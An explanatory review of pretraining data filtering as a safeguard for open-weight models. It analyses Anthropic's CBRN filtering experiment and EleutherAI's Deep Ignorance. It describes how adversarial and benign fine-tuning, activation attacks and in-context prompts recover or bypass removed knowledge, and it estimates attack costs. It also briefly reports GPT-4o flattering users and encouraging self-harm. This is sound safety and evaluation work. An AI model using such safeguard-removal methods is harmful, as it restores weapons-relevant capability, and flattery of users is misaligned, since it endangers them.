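# Filtering hazardous content from training data as evidence that an open-weight model is safe to release

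## What a claim about filtered training data would have to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and the published models now trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

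Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers inspect the model and lets organisations run it on their own machines, without sending data elsewhere. It also makes the model available to anyone who wants help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some developers respond to this risk by filtering material linked to such weapons out of the data before training, and they cite the filtering when they publish the weights. A release usually leaves out the training data, so the public receives the model and a sentence or two about what it was trained on.

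### How a model acquires its knowledge

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model reads data as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token. The data can run to trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

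Many developers then add a shorter stage, called annealing or midtraining, on better text, typically with a larger share of specialist material and of questions with answers. Next, in post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow some instructions and refuse others. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Anyone with the weights can do it, and most people who fine-tune models have ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a less common language or to one firm's documents.

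### Why the usual safeguards fail after release

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers with separate programs, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

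The screening programs are separate from the weights, so a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Monitoring ends too, because the developer no longer sees the prompts. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but it mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge rather than removing it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that further fine-tuning can quickly revive.

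Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, but the results so far are poor. Casper and colleagues report that in independent tests, the best methods withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is meant to restore a capability that the developer removed or suppressed. (A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples.) Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safeguard, so a user may remove it by accident. Others remove safeguards on purpose, and thousands of open-weight text models altered in this way are in circulation.

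### From parameter count to training data

Larger models have generally been more capable, so the number of parameters was a convenient first guess at the risk of a release. Size also limited who could use a model, since the largest ones need expensive hardware. As small models have improved, parameter count has become a less reliable guide to both risk and access.

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured the improvement up to that year. They define a model's capability density as ρ = N̂ / N, where N is its number of parameters and N̂ is the number a reference model would need to reach the same test score. Among 29 widely used open models, the highest density at time t followed ln ρ = At + B, with A at about 0.007 per day, so it doubled every 3.3 months. If that rate held for a year, a new model could match one from the start of that year with about a thirteenth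 of the parameters. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the exact rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference model, but even a much slower rate would undermine a fixed size limit within a few years.

The trend does not seem to cover everything a model learns. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) separates skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, from arbitrary facts, which a model has to store one by one. Li tested recall of such facts with obscure questions, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within statistical error. This is a single-author preprint, and founding years are very different from laboratory protocols. Still, if the result holds, parameter count remains a fair guide to how many obscure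 facts a model can store. Finding out which facts those are requires looking at the training data.

EleutherAI, the research organisation behind much of the paper *Deep Ignorance*, argues for filtering in a blog post of the same name. If a model never learned how to make a bomb, it is unlikely to be much help to a bomb-maker even after losing every safeguard. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user can still teach the model that capability, an objection to filtering that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had raised two years earlier in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering among the mitigations for open-weight models but warns that it may also impair beneficial capabilities.

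### Six questions

A developer who removes hazardous training data and concludes that release is low-risk is predicting what strangers will be able to do with the model, possibly years later. Six questions need to be answered before the removal can support that prediction.

1. *Did the developer find and remove the material at every training stage?* The developer first has to draw a line between the forget domain, the subject that the model should be ignorant of, and the retain domain, everything it should still know. Then a program has to apply that line to hundreds of millions of documents in many languages. The same information may turn up in a journal article, a lecture transcript or an exam paper, and a filter that recognises one form can miss another. Annealing deserves particular suspicion, because developers often add scientific text there. A filter on the pretraining data alone would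 leave that text untouched. Nor is it clear how complete the removal has to be: Casper and colleagues leave open whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more extensive filtering.

2. *Does the model lack the capability as a result?* Models can combine harmless pieces of information into conclusions that no single document contains. Nobody has a theory that predicts which capabilities a given body of text will produce, so the developer has to test the trained model. A count of deleted documents cannot stand in for that test. The words "as a result" matter too, since a weak model may fail for reasons unrelated to the filter.

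3. *What does it cost to put the capability back?* Tamper resistance is the amount of data, computing and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights. For a filtered model one can express part of it as a recovery cost: the computing, in operations or dollars, after which the filtered model matches one that never went through the filter. Computing alone may deter few people. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether the need for suitable training text is a serious obstacle. The expense also has to fall on only one party. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for users who could never have done the work themselves. An estimate based on the average user would therefore be far too comforting.

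4. *Can a user supply the missing information at the time of use?* In-context retrieval is a model's use of information placed in its prompt or found by a search tool, as opposed to information stored in its weights. A user might paste in a textbook chapter that the filter kept out of training. O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial defence here: a person who can find the right document could read it without the model, so the model may add little. That depends on how much of the difficulty lies in finding the document and how much in understanding and applying it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model would be a worse research assistant as well as a more ignorant one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

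5. *Does the tested knowledge track the ability to do harm?* Developers cannot openly publish an exam on how to build a weapon. They test something safer, and the value of the result depends on how closely the two go together.

6. *Can an outsider check the claim?* Several large developers have mentioned filtering in their documentation. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements in 2025, they found none that gave precise details of what the developer had removed, by what method, in what quantity, or how it had judged success. EleutherAI attributes the general secrecy about pretraining to competition and the fear of copyright suits. Filtering for weapons adds a better reason for reticence, because a full list of the removed documents would be a reading list for the wrong people.

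Good answers to all six questions would still not show how much danger a release adds, because that also depends on which other models are available. If equally capable unfiltered models are already free to download, releasing a filtered one adds little danger, and withholding it would prevent little. Tse and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk of a release, and it can change from month to month while the model stays the same.

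### Testing for missing knowledge

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, is a widely used public test made up of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Their paper counted 1,520 biology questions, but the version now in use has 1,273, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning. The questions test less dangerous knowledge as a proxy for knowledge too hazardous to test openly. Li and colleagues looked for precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous material. They had at least two experts from different organisations check each question, and excluded questions that experts considered sensitive.

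Random guessing on a four-option test gets 25% of the answers right on average, so 25% is the baseline. A model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest will score k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing only a fifth of the material. On 1,273 questions, a guesser will usually score within about two and a half points of 25%, so a difference between 25% and 27% could be due to chance.

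A filtered model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing on WMDP-Bio with very little knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also gave three language models the options without the questions, and each got at least half right. One remedy is to drop the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way, which leaves 868.

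The other remedy is cloze scoring. The tester gives the model the question with one answer at a time, so the model cannot compare the options. The tester then records the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrects for length, and counts the highest-rated answer as the model's choice. Random choice still gives 25%. Removing questions that make no sense in this form, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, leaves 1,076. Cloze scoring is also harder than multiple choice, so low scores on the two are not interchangeable evidence of ignorance.

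Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score on the test probably lacks the knowledge to assist an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to use its knowledge. They kept 122 biology questions private because these contained sensitive information, and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. In each case, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This supports using proxy questions to estimate more hazardous factual knowledge. It does not show that accuracy on either set predicts success in a laboratory, where an attacker would need help with planning, equipment and failed experiments. The argument about low scores also assumes that the model has to work from memory.

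The benchmark comes with a collection of the scientific papers behind its biology questions. A developer who builds a filter from those papers may remove a larger share of the tested material than of the rest of the subject. The score would then understate how much the model knows about the subject.

To estimate what a filter did, the developer needs an unfiltered twin, a model trained in the same way on the same data with nothing removed. If a filtered model scores 30%, the filter may be responsible, but the model may also be too small, have been trained too briefly, or have seen too few multiple-choice questions to handle the format. Comparing it with another company's model can't separate these explanations, because the two will differ in size, data and much else. If the twin scores 55%, the filter lowered the score by an estimated 25 points, and the same comparison on the retain domain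 shows what the filter damaged. If the twin also scores near chance, the comparison is useless, because the twin had no knowledge for a filter to prevent. The twin's score also defines full recovery, so without it the developer can't measure the effort needed to recover the filtered knowledge.

Even this comparison is slightly flawed. The developer must either train the filtered model on less text or replace the removed documents with repeated or substitute ones, so the two models differ in slightly more than the filtered subject. Cost is a larger problem. Training an unfiltered version of a leading model takes a second full pretraining run, and the developer ends up with a model that has exactly the knowledge it wanted to keep out of circulation. Training a pair of small models is far cheaper, but the developer then has to show that the filter's effect on them also holds for the large model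 it intends to release.

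## Anthropic's experiment: removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

In August 2025 Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compares models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues scored each document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, removed those above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. On a test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would be expected to score 25%, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered model 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above 25%.

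Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so the experiment did not accompany an open-weight release. It still helps in judging such releases because it measured the effect of filtering, which large developers had mostly just asserted.

### Choosing a filter

The filter was a classifier, a program that in this case sorted documents into harmful and harmless. Chen and colleagues had no documents already labelled this way to test it on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's larger models at the time, to write some. A version of the model without refusal training produced the harmful documents by answering questions from WMDP, the weapons-knowledge benchmark by Li and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general test of school and university subjects.

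The researchers tried six methods, by their own count. The one that needed the least compute scored documents by how densely they used names associated with CBRN weapons. FastText, which needed slightly more, learned which words and pairs of words were typical of harmful text. Another method compared an ordinary language model with one specialised in hazardous material. If the specialised model predicted a document much better than the ordinary one did, the document probably contained similar material. Two others relied on a "constitution", written rules about what counts as harmful. In the prompted version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used these rules to flag harmful documents. In the fine-tuned version, a much smaller model learned the distinction from labelled examples.

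The prompted classifier did best on the synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one with 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1. But running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They also tested whether combining it with the list of names or the prompted classifier improved its results.

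The list of names did not consistently help. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter useless, since the resulting models did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. The classifier with the highest score was thus part of the least effective filter, so a classifier's accuracy alone is weak evidence about the model trained on the filtered data.

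Chen and colleagues also read samples of the text their classifier had flagged and found the kind of material they wanted to remove. Reading flagged text is useful for checking for false alarms, but it doesn't help find hazardous text the classifier missed.

### Why a good classifier can remove mostly harmless text

Recall is the share of hazardous documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), so a low value of either lowers it.

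Precision depends heavily on how rare the hazardous documents are. In an invented example, a collection of 100 million documents contains 10,000 hazardous ones. A filter with 95% recall removes 9,500 of these and leaves 500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the almost 100 million harmless documents, it removes about a million of them. The table compares this with the same filter's result on a small test set, half of it hazardous.

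| Invented example | Test set of 20,000 documents | Collection of 100 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Hazardous documents left in | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless documents removed | 100 | 999,900 |
| Precision | 99% | 0.9% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The filter distinguishes hazardous from harmless documents equally well in both columns. Its F1 score is much lower for the full collection because harmless documents are much more common there. Chen and colleagues measured their score of 0.94 on synthetic documents. Converting it into an error count for their pretraining data would require knowing how rare hazardous text was in that data and how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless documents.

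Raising the threshold saves harmless documents but lets more hazardous ones through. Developers may reasonably accept low precision to get high recall, since the million harmless documents removed by mistake are only 1% of the invented collection. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports, for example, that the biology classifier behind *Deep Ignorance* had 44% precision at 98% recall. However, the losses will be uneven across subjects. If the invented collection held three million ordinary chemistry and biology documents, and all the false alarms came from these, the filter would remove a third of them.

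The 500 missed documents are harder to judge. They are a tiny fraction of the collection, but a model may learn a lot from them. Experiments with deliberate labelling errors suggest that missing even a small share of the hazardous text can undo much of a filter's effect.

Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the data their filter removed or how many parameters their models have, describing the models only as medium-sized. This makes it hard to compare their filter with others. Casper and colleagues note that model cards, the documents developers publish to describe a model, also often omit the amount of data filtered.

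### A third of a small margin

The comparison was well designed. For each pair of models, Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool, so the filtered model trained on as many examples as the unfiltered one.

For multiple-choice tests, they divided the filtered model's margin above chance by the unfiltered model's margin. At the threshold they selected, this gives

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

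Filtering reduced the margin above chance from 8.7 points to 5.8, a drop of 33%. Chen and colleagues report an error of ±0.4 for each score. If these are independent standard errors, the drop is unlikely to be noise, but the 33% is uncertain by five or six percentage points in either direction.

Filtering therefore left most of the measured knowledge in place, though there was little to begin with. Allowing for lucky guesses, a score of 33.7% corresponds to knowledge of about 12% of the answers, and 30.8% to about 8%. Current open-weight models score far higher. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, lists four that score 78% to 86% on the biology part of WMDP and 65% to 77% on the chemistry part.

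The experiment compared only one medium-sized pair of models, so it can't show whether filtering would also remove a third of the margin over chance in a model that would otherwise score 75%. If it did, that model would still score about 58%, and it would be a stretch to call it ignorant of the subject. But the effect of filtering may grow with model size, in which case the experiment understates what the same filter could do.

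The 33% figure may also overstate the effect of filtering, even for the models tested. Chen and colleagues chose the classifier and threshold after seeing how models trained on the filtered data performed on the same tests. The best of several settings usually owes part of its advantage to luck, so a fresh set of questions would have given a fairer estimate. The researchers also used WMDP questions both to generate the synthetic harmful documents for comparing classifiers and to measure the trained models' knowledge, so the filter may have removed a larger share of the tested material than of other harmful material.

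The filter appears to have done little harm to other abilities. Chen and colleagues tested performance on MMLU as a whole, mathematics, prose and computer code. They scored MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, because a filter for weapons text was most likely to damage those subjects. For prose and code they used perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token. At the selected threshold, they found no significant loss of performance on any of these tests. Only the mathematics results were erratic across thresholds. Filtering helped at some and hurt at others, which looks more like noise than damage.

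This is encouraging, but a model that knows so little about weapons may also have had little advanced science to lose. Filtering could remove more useful knowledge from a model that chemists and biologists want to use. Chen and colleagues conclude that they could separate harmful from harmless data effectively. Anthropic is more cautious in a later post, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It calls filtering "a blunt instrument", mainly because each training run produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities, so a developer who wants a second version for trusted laboratories has to train it separately. Anthropic adds that some dangerous knowledge may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate the two cleanly.

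For an open-weight release, the largest gap is that Chen and colleagues did not measure resistance to fine-tuning. They list it as future work, along with how much of the lost capability a user could restore by putting information in the prompt. The experiment therefore provides evidence that filtering can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge at release, but it does not estimate how hard that knowledge would be to recover.

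The experiment also did not test whether the model could give practical assistance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A filter that lowers multiple-choice scores might not weaken this ability to the same degree.

### What is known about chemistry

Anthropic's filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but WMDP, the test used to measure its effect, covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Chen and colleagues report a single CBRN score, and they also combine chemistry with biology in the test of harmless science.

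According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. If Chen and colleagues used all of them, biology made up about three quarters of the score. A fall of 3.8 points in biology with no change in chemistry would then produce the 2.9-point fall they report, but so would a much larger fall in chemistry alone. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the filter works well on chemistry or has no effect on it.

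No other published study appears to have targeted hazardous chemistry and compared the filtered model with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data. The closest is by Shilov and colleagues, who trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their weaker filter removed only articles classified as biology. The stricter one also removed chemistry, medicine and environmental science, since articles in those fields may also contain biology.

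The stricter filter made the model worse at predicting biology text, as intended, but disproportionately harmed its performance on neighbouring subjects. The stricter filtering was also slightly harder to undo. The model needed fine-tuning on 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model, compared with 85 million for the weaker filter. Shilov and colleagues considered their models too small for a meaningful WMDP score. They treated chemistry as a neighbour of the forget domain, so their results are not direct evidence about chemical weapons.

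Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) come closer to the nuclear part of CBRN in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They compared ordinary filtering with a method that confines selected knowledge to removable parts of a model. They tested both on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, but not on chemistry. Their nuclear text consisted of physics research papers, and they measured how well models predicted such text but did not test whether the models could answer questions about weapons.

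There is much more evidence on biology. O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter to remove hazardous biology from a language model's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) covers the removal of medical text, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) provides a controlled comparison for models that learn from proteins instead of ordinary language. None of these studies can simply substitute for evidence on chemistry, where hazardous and ordinary text may overlap in different ways.

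*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a study of full-text search over training data, found very high counts for the names of common chemicals that are also linked to weapons. Most of these mentions probably have nothing to do with making a weapon, so a filter that removed every document containing one of the names would discard a lot of harmless text. The study also found many occurrences of rarer, more clearly weapons-related terms in languages other than English, which a filter developed only on English documents could miss.

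Few controlled studies exist, partly because of their cost. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that such work is too expensive and time-consuming for most academic and non-profit groups. Researchers would also need a larger chemistry test. With 408 questions, a model that guesses every answer will usually score between about 21% and 29%, so a change as small as the one in Anthropic's combined score would be hard to distinguish from chance.

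## Deep Ignorance: biology text removed from a 6.9-billion-parameter model

*Deep Ignorance* measures how well a model trained without hazardous biology text withstands fine-tuning, and how much of the lost capability a user can restore through the prompt. Chen and colleagues had left both measurements for later work. EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released the study in August 2025, the same month as Anthropic's experiment, and published the final version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material.

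### A keyword list and a classifier

The pretraining data came from an English-language web collection of about 410 million documents, or 500 billion tokens. Running a large language model over all of it would have taken a great deal of computation, so O'Brien and colleagues began with a list of terms. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to search about 15,000 of the scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio for technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to check that each term, on its own, related to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, 91.58% of the pretraining documents, went into the training data without further review.

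On a labelled test set that included web documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. (Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to the study's classifier, but they belong to the keyword stage.) More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The share is far smaller on the open web, so precision there must be much lower than 44%.

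In the second stage, a classifier estimates the probability that each document flagged by the list is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues built it from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to sorting text, and trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Their original hazardous examples were all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite these as lecture transcripts, exams and articles to add variety. They removed any flagged document whose estimated probability of being hazardous was above about 1%.

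Deep Ignorance also tests a filter with a 50% cutoff, which removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the keyword list removes on its own. If the classifier is roughly right, most of the text the list removes is harmless.

Building both filtering stages and running them over all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² needed to train one model. That count includes the operations the large language model used to prepare examples. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, so a developer can't plausibly claim that filtering takes too much computing. Showing that it worked takes more, because each additional model, including the otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, took about five days on 128 processors. A $476,000 computing contract covered the project's pretraining runs.

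### What the filtered models knew

All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in annealing. Half of the annealing data was more web text, and most of the rest was research papers, encyclopedia articles, and questions and instructions with answers. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than is usual at this stage, partly to give the unfiltered counterpart a respectable score on WMDP-Bio. They filtered the annealing data as well as the pretraining data.

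The paper focuses on two filtered models. For the "strong filter" model, O'Brien and colleagues removed every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" model had the same pretraining data, but in annealing the final decision was based on the classifier, which removed 4.96% of the documents. The researchers replaced these with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science in the data about the same. The names are a little misleading, because both models were trained on strictly filtered data for ten elevenths of their training.

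The table gives the share of correct answers. On the three WMDP-Bio rows, random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, 868 questions left after removing the most guessable | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, cloze scoring, 1,076 questions | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, school and university subjects | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
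| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| LAMBADA, last word of a passage | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| HellaSwag, plausible continuations | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

Both filtered models score within sampling error of chance with cloze scoring, but not with multiple choice. On the 868 questions, the weak filter removed half of the twin's margin above chance and the strong filter removed 42%. Both figures are closer to the 33% that Chen and colleagues reported than to the 100% that would bring the models down to chance.

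O'Brien and colleagues suspect that general tricks for multiple-choice tests account for some of the scores in that format. This is plausible, because the set of 868 still contains questions that two of the three screening models had guessed. But the cloze test understates a model's knowledge. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model from Google, scores 61% on the full test and only 36% in cloze form. The filtered models probably retained some of the tested knowledge, though much less than the twin.

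To test whether the filter had lowered scores by removing exam-like text and leaving the models unused to exams, O'Brien and colleagues trained the twin and the weak-filter model on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice items, after removing any with listed terms. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at ten points. The result also doesn't seem to depend on one lucky training run. The team tried all four combinations of keyword-only and two-stage filtering across pretraining and annealing, and all the resulting models scored between 24% and 27% in cloze form.

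The side effects of filtering were small. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology, by 1.7 points, and the weak filter barely changed it. The weak filter's higher average on the four general tests comes almost entirely from LAMBADA. The twin's LAMBADA score also rose by almost ten points after the exam practice, so the higher average doesn't show that filtering improves a model. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering caused no loss of ability outside biology. A biologist choosing a model would want a test of the broader claim that it caused no loss at all.

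The unfiltered twin was not a strong model. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, then used their remaining compute to train filtered versions. Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger, scores 72%. They also skipped the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, since their tests needed only short answers to single questions. None of the models, filtered or unfiltered, could have guided a user through a long project, so the scores don't directly measure that kind of help. All the models were the same size.

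### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

For an open-weight release, the scores so far matter less than how far someone can raise them by tampering with the model. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with Circuit-Breaking, which in earlier tests was the most tamper-resistant method that works on a finished model. Circuit-Breaking trains the model so that harmless text still produces its usual pattern of internal activity but hazardous text does not, which makes the model incoherent on the hazardous subject. A variant simulates an attacker by disturbing the internal activity during this training, so that the model learns to resist it.

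To attack the models, the researchers fine-tuned them on the scientific papers that accompany WMDP-Bio, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They list ten earlier studies that tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from protected models by fine-tuning. The longest attack in those studies ran for 3,000 steps, and six of the studies stopped at 500 or fewer. Step counts are only roughly comparable, since a step can cover a few examples or more than a hundred.

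The attack soon undid Circuit-Breaking on the unfiltered twin, and the model's score returned to the level of the twin without it. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering outperforms such methods by more than a factor of ten. The filtered models also improved during the attack, as curves in the paper show. After the whole attack, they were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered baseline, according to the accompanying blog post. An earlier summary, collected in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (O'Brien, 2026), describes them as "still well below" it.

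Later accounts have both overstated and understated this result. *Deep Ignorance* claims that the models resist fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* restates this as a finding that recovering the lost performance takes up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which makes that figure the most that recovery could require. But the experiment stopped at 305 million tokens with the filtered models still behind, so it supports only the original claim and doesn't show how much more fine-tuning an attacker would need.

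The filtered models acquired some of the missing knowledge during the attack. A University of Oxford press release therefore overstates the result when it quotes Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training.

Even the careful version of the claim holds only for the attacks in the study. O'Brien and colleagues made their attacks as strong as they could, but think others would probably extract more of the filtered knowledge from the models. The amount of training needed to recover that knowledge is therefore unknown. It exceeds 305 million tokens with their method and data, but a better method might need less.

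O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered models harder to teach by adding biology papers they had filled with false information. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Because false statements can't teach correct facts, the researchers suspect that the text's resemblance to real biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If that is right, some of the improvement after fine-tuning on real papers may have the same cause, and the filtered models may have learned less than their scores suggest.

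In *DETER*, however, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that filtered models recovered very quickly on a different measure. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on medical papers. After about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, the largest filtered model predicted unseen medical papers as well as its unfiltered counterpart. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not caught up after 3,000 times as many tokens.

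The two numbers are not directly comparable. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token, and a model can reduce its loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a question about a virus takes a particular fact. Their subject was also far broader and their models smaller. Still, a developer's figure for how much training it takes to undo a filter is hard to interpret without knowing the test, because the same filter could look weak on one measure and durable on another. Glarou and Jaggi also supplemented filtering by interrupting pretraining at intervals to push the model away from medical text, which raised the figure from 100,000 tokens to about two million.

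### Fine-tuning on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with encyclopedia text instead of the biology papers. The two methods differed most in this test. Circuit-Breaking quickly stopped working, even though none of the new text concerned biological threats, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

This result is perhaps the study's best evidence that a filtered model lacks the hazardous knowledge rather than merely suppressing it. If the knowledge had been present but blocked, almost any change to the weights might have exposed it, as happened with Circuit-Breaking. The result also matters in practice because ordinary users could disable Circuit-Breaking without noticing, and an attacker could do so deliberately without any hazardous text. Filtering prevents this kind of attack, which is the easiest to carry out.

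Filtering had a more mixed record against other attacks. One attack shifts the model's internal activity while it reads the prompt, without changing the weights. This worked surprisingly well on the filtered models in multiple-choice form but failed in cloze form, which again suggests that the attacks partly bring out test-taking skill. Circuit-Breaking with a simulated attacker resisted this attack better on multiple choice. Circuit-Breaking also did better than filtering when the attacker placed sixteen solved questions in the prompt. Filtering did better, on average, against prompts that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. Models with both protections did best overall.

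### Is data or computing the obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone able to run a hundred steps almost certainly has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good training text to be the hard part. They cite Li and colleagues, who reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and infer that a suitable collection might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert time.

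The computing is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one fine-tuning run costs about $50, at $5 an hour for each processor. O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two processors, but their wording leaves unclear whether that covers all four of their runs or each one. The estimate assumes it covers all four. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost $170.

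The paper's figures for pretraining allow a check. One model took about 15,600 processor-hours for 550 billion tokens, and 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of that:

15,600 / 1,800 ≈ 8.7 processor-hours, or about $43.

The lower estimate is probably right, but it is the cost of one attack, and the attacks in the study did not fully restore the filtered models to the level of the unfiltered one. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* says that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100, which the experiment does not establish. The practical conclusion hardly changes, because even at ten times the price, the cost of computing would stop very few people.

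The case for filtering as a lasting safeguard therefore depends on the data, and the $200,000 figure is weaker support than it looks. It covers three subjects, including biology, and includes the cost of writing exam questions and having experts check them, which an attacker doesn't need to do. The biology collection used for fine-tuning consists of 24,453 published papers, and the work is in choosing which papers to include.

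Software can do much of that sorting. The study's filter picked relevant documents out of more than 400 million, using less than 1% of the compute needed to train a model. The same tool could be used to collect such text instead of discarding it. O'Brien and colleagues seem aware of this, since they published their models but withheld the documents they had removed. The filter still needed experts to label tens of thousands of papers, but one group can do that labelling for everyone.

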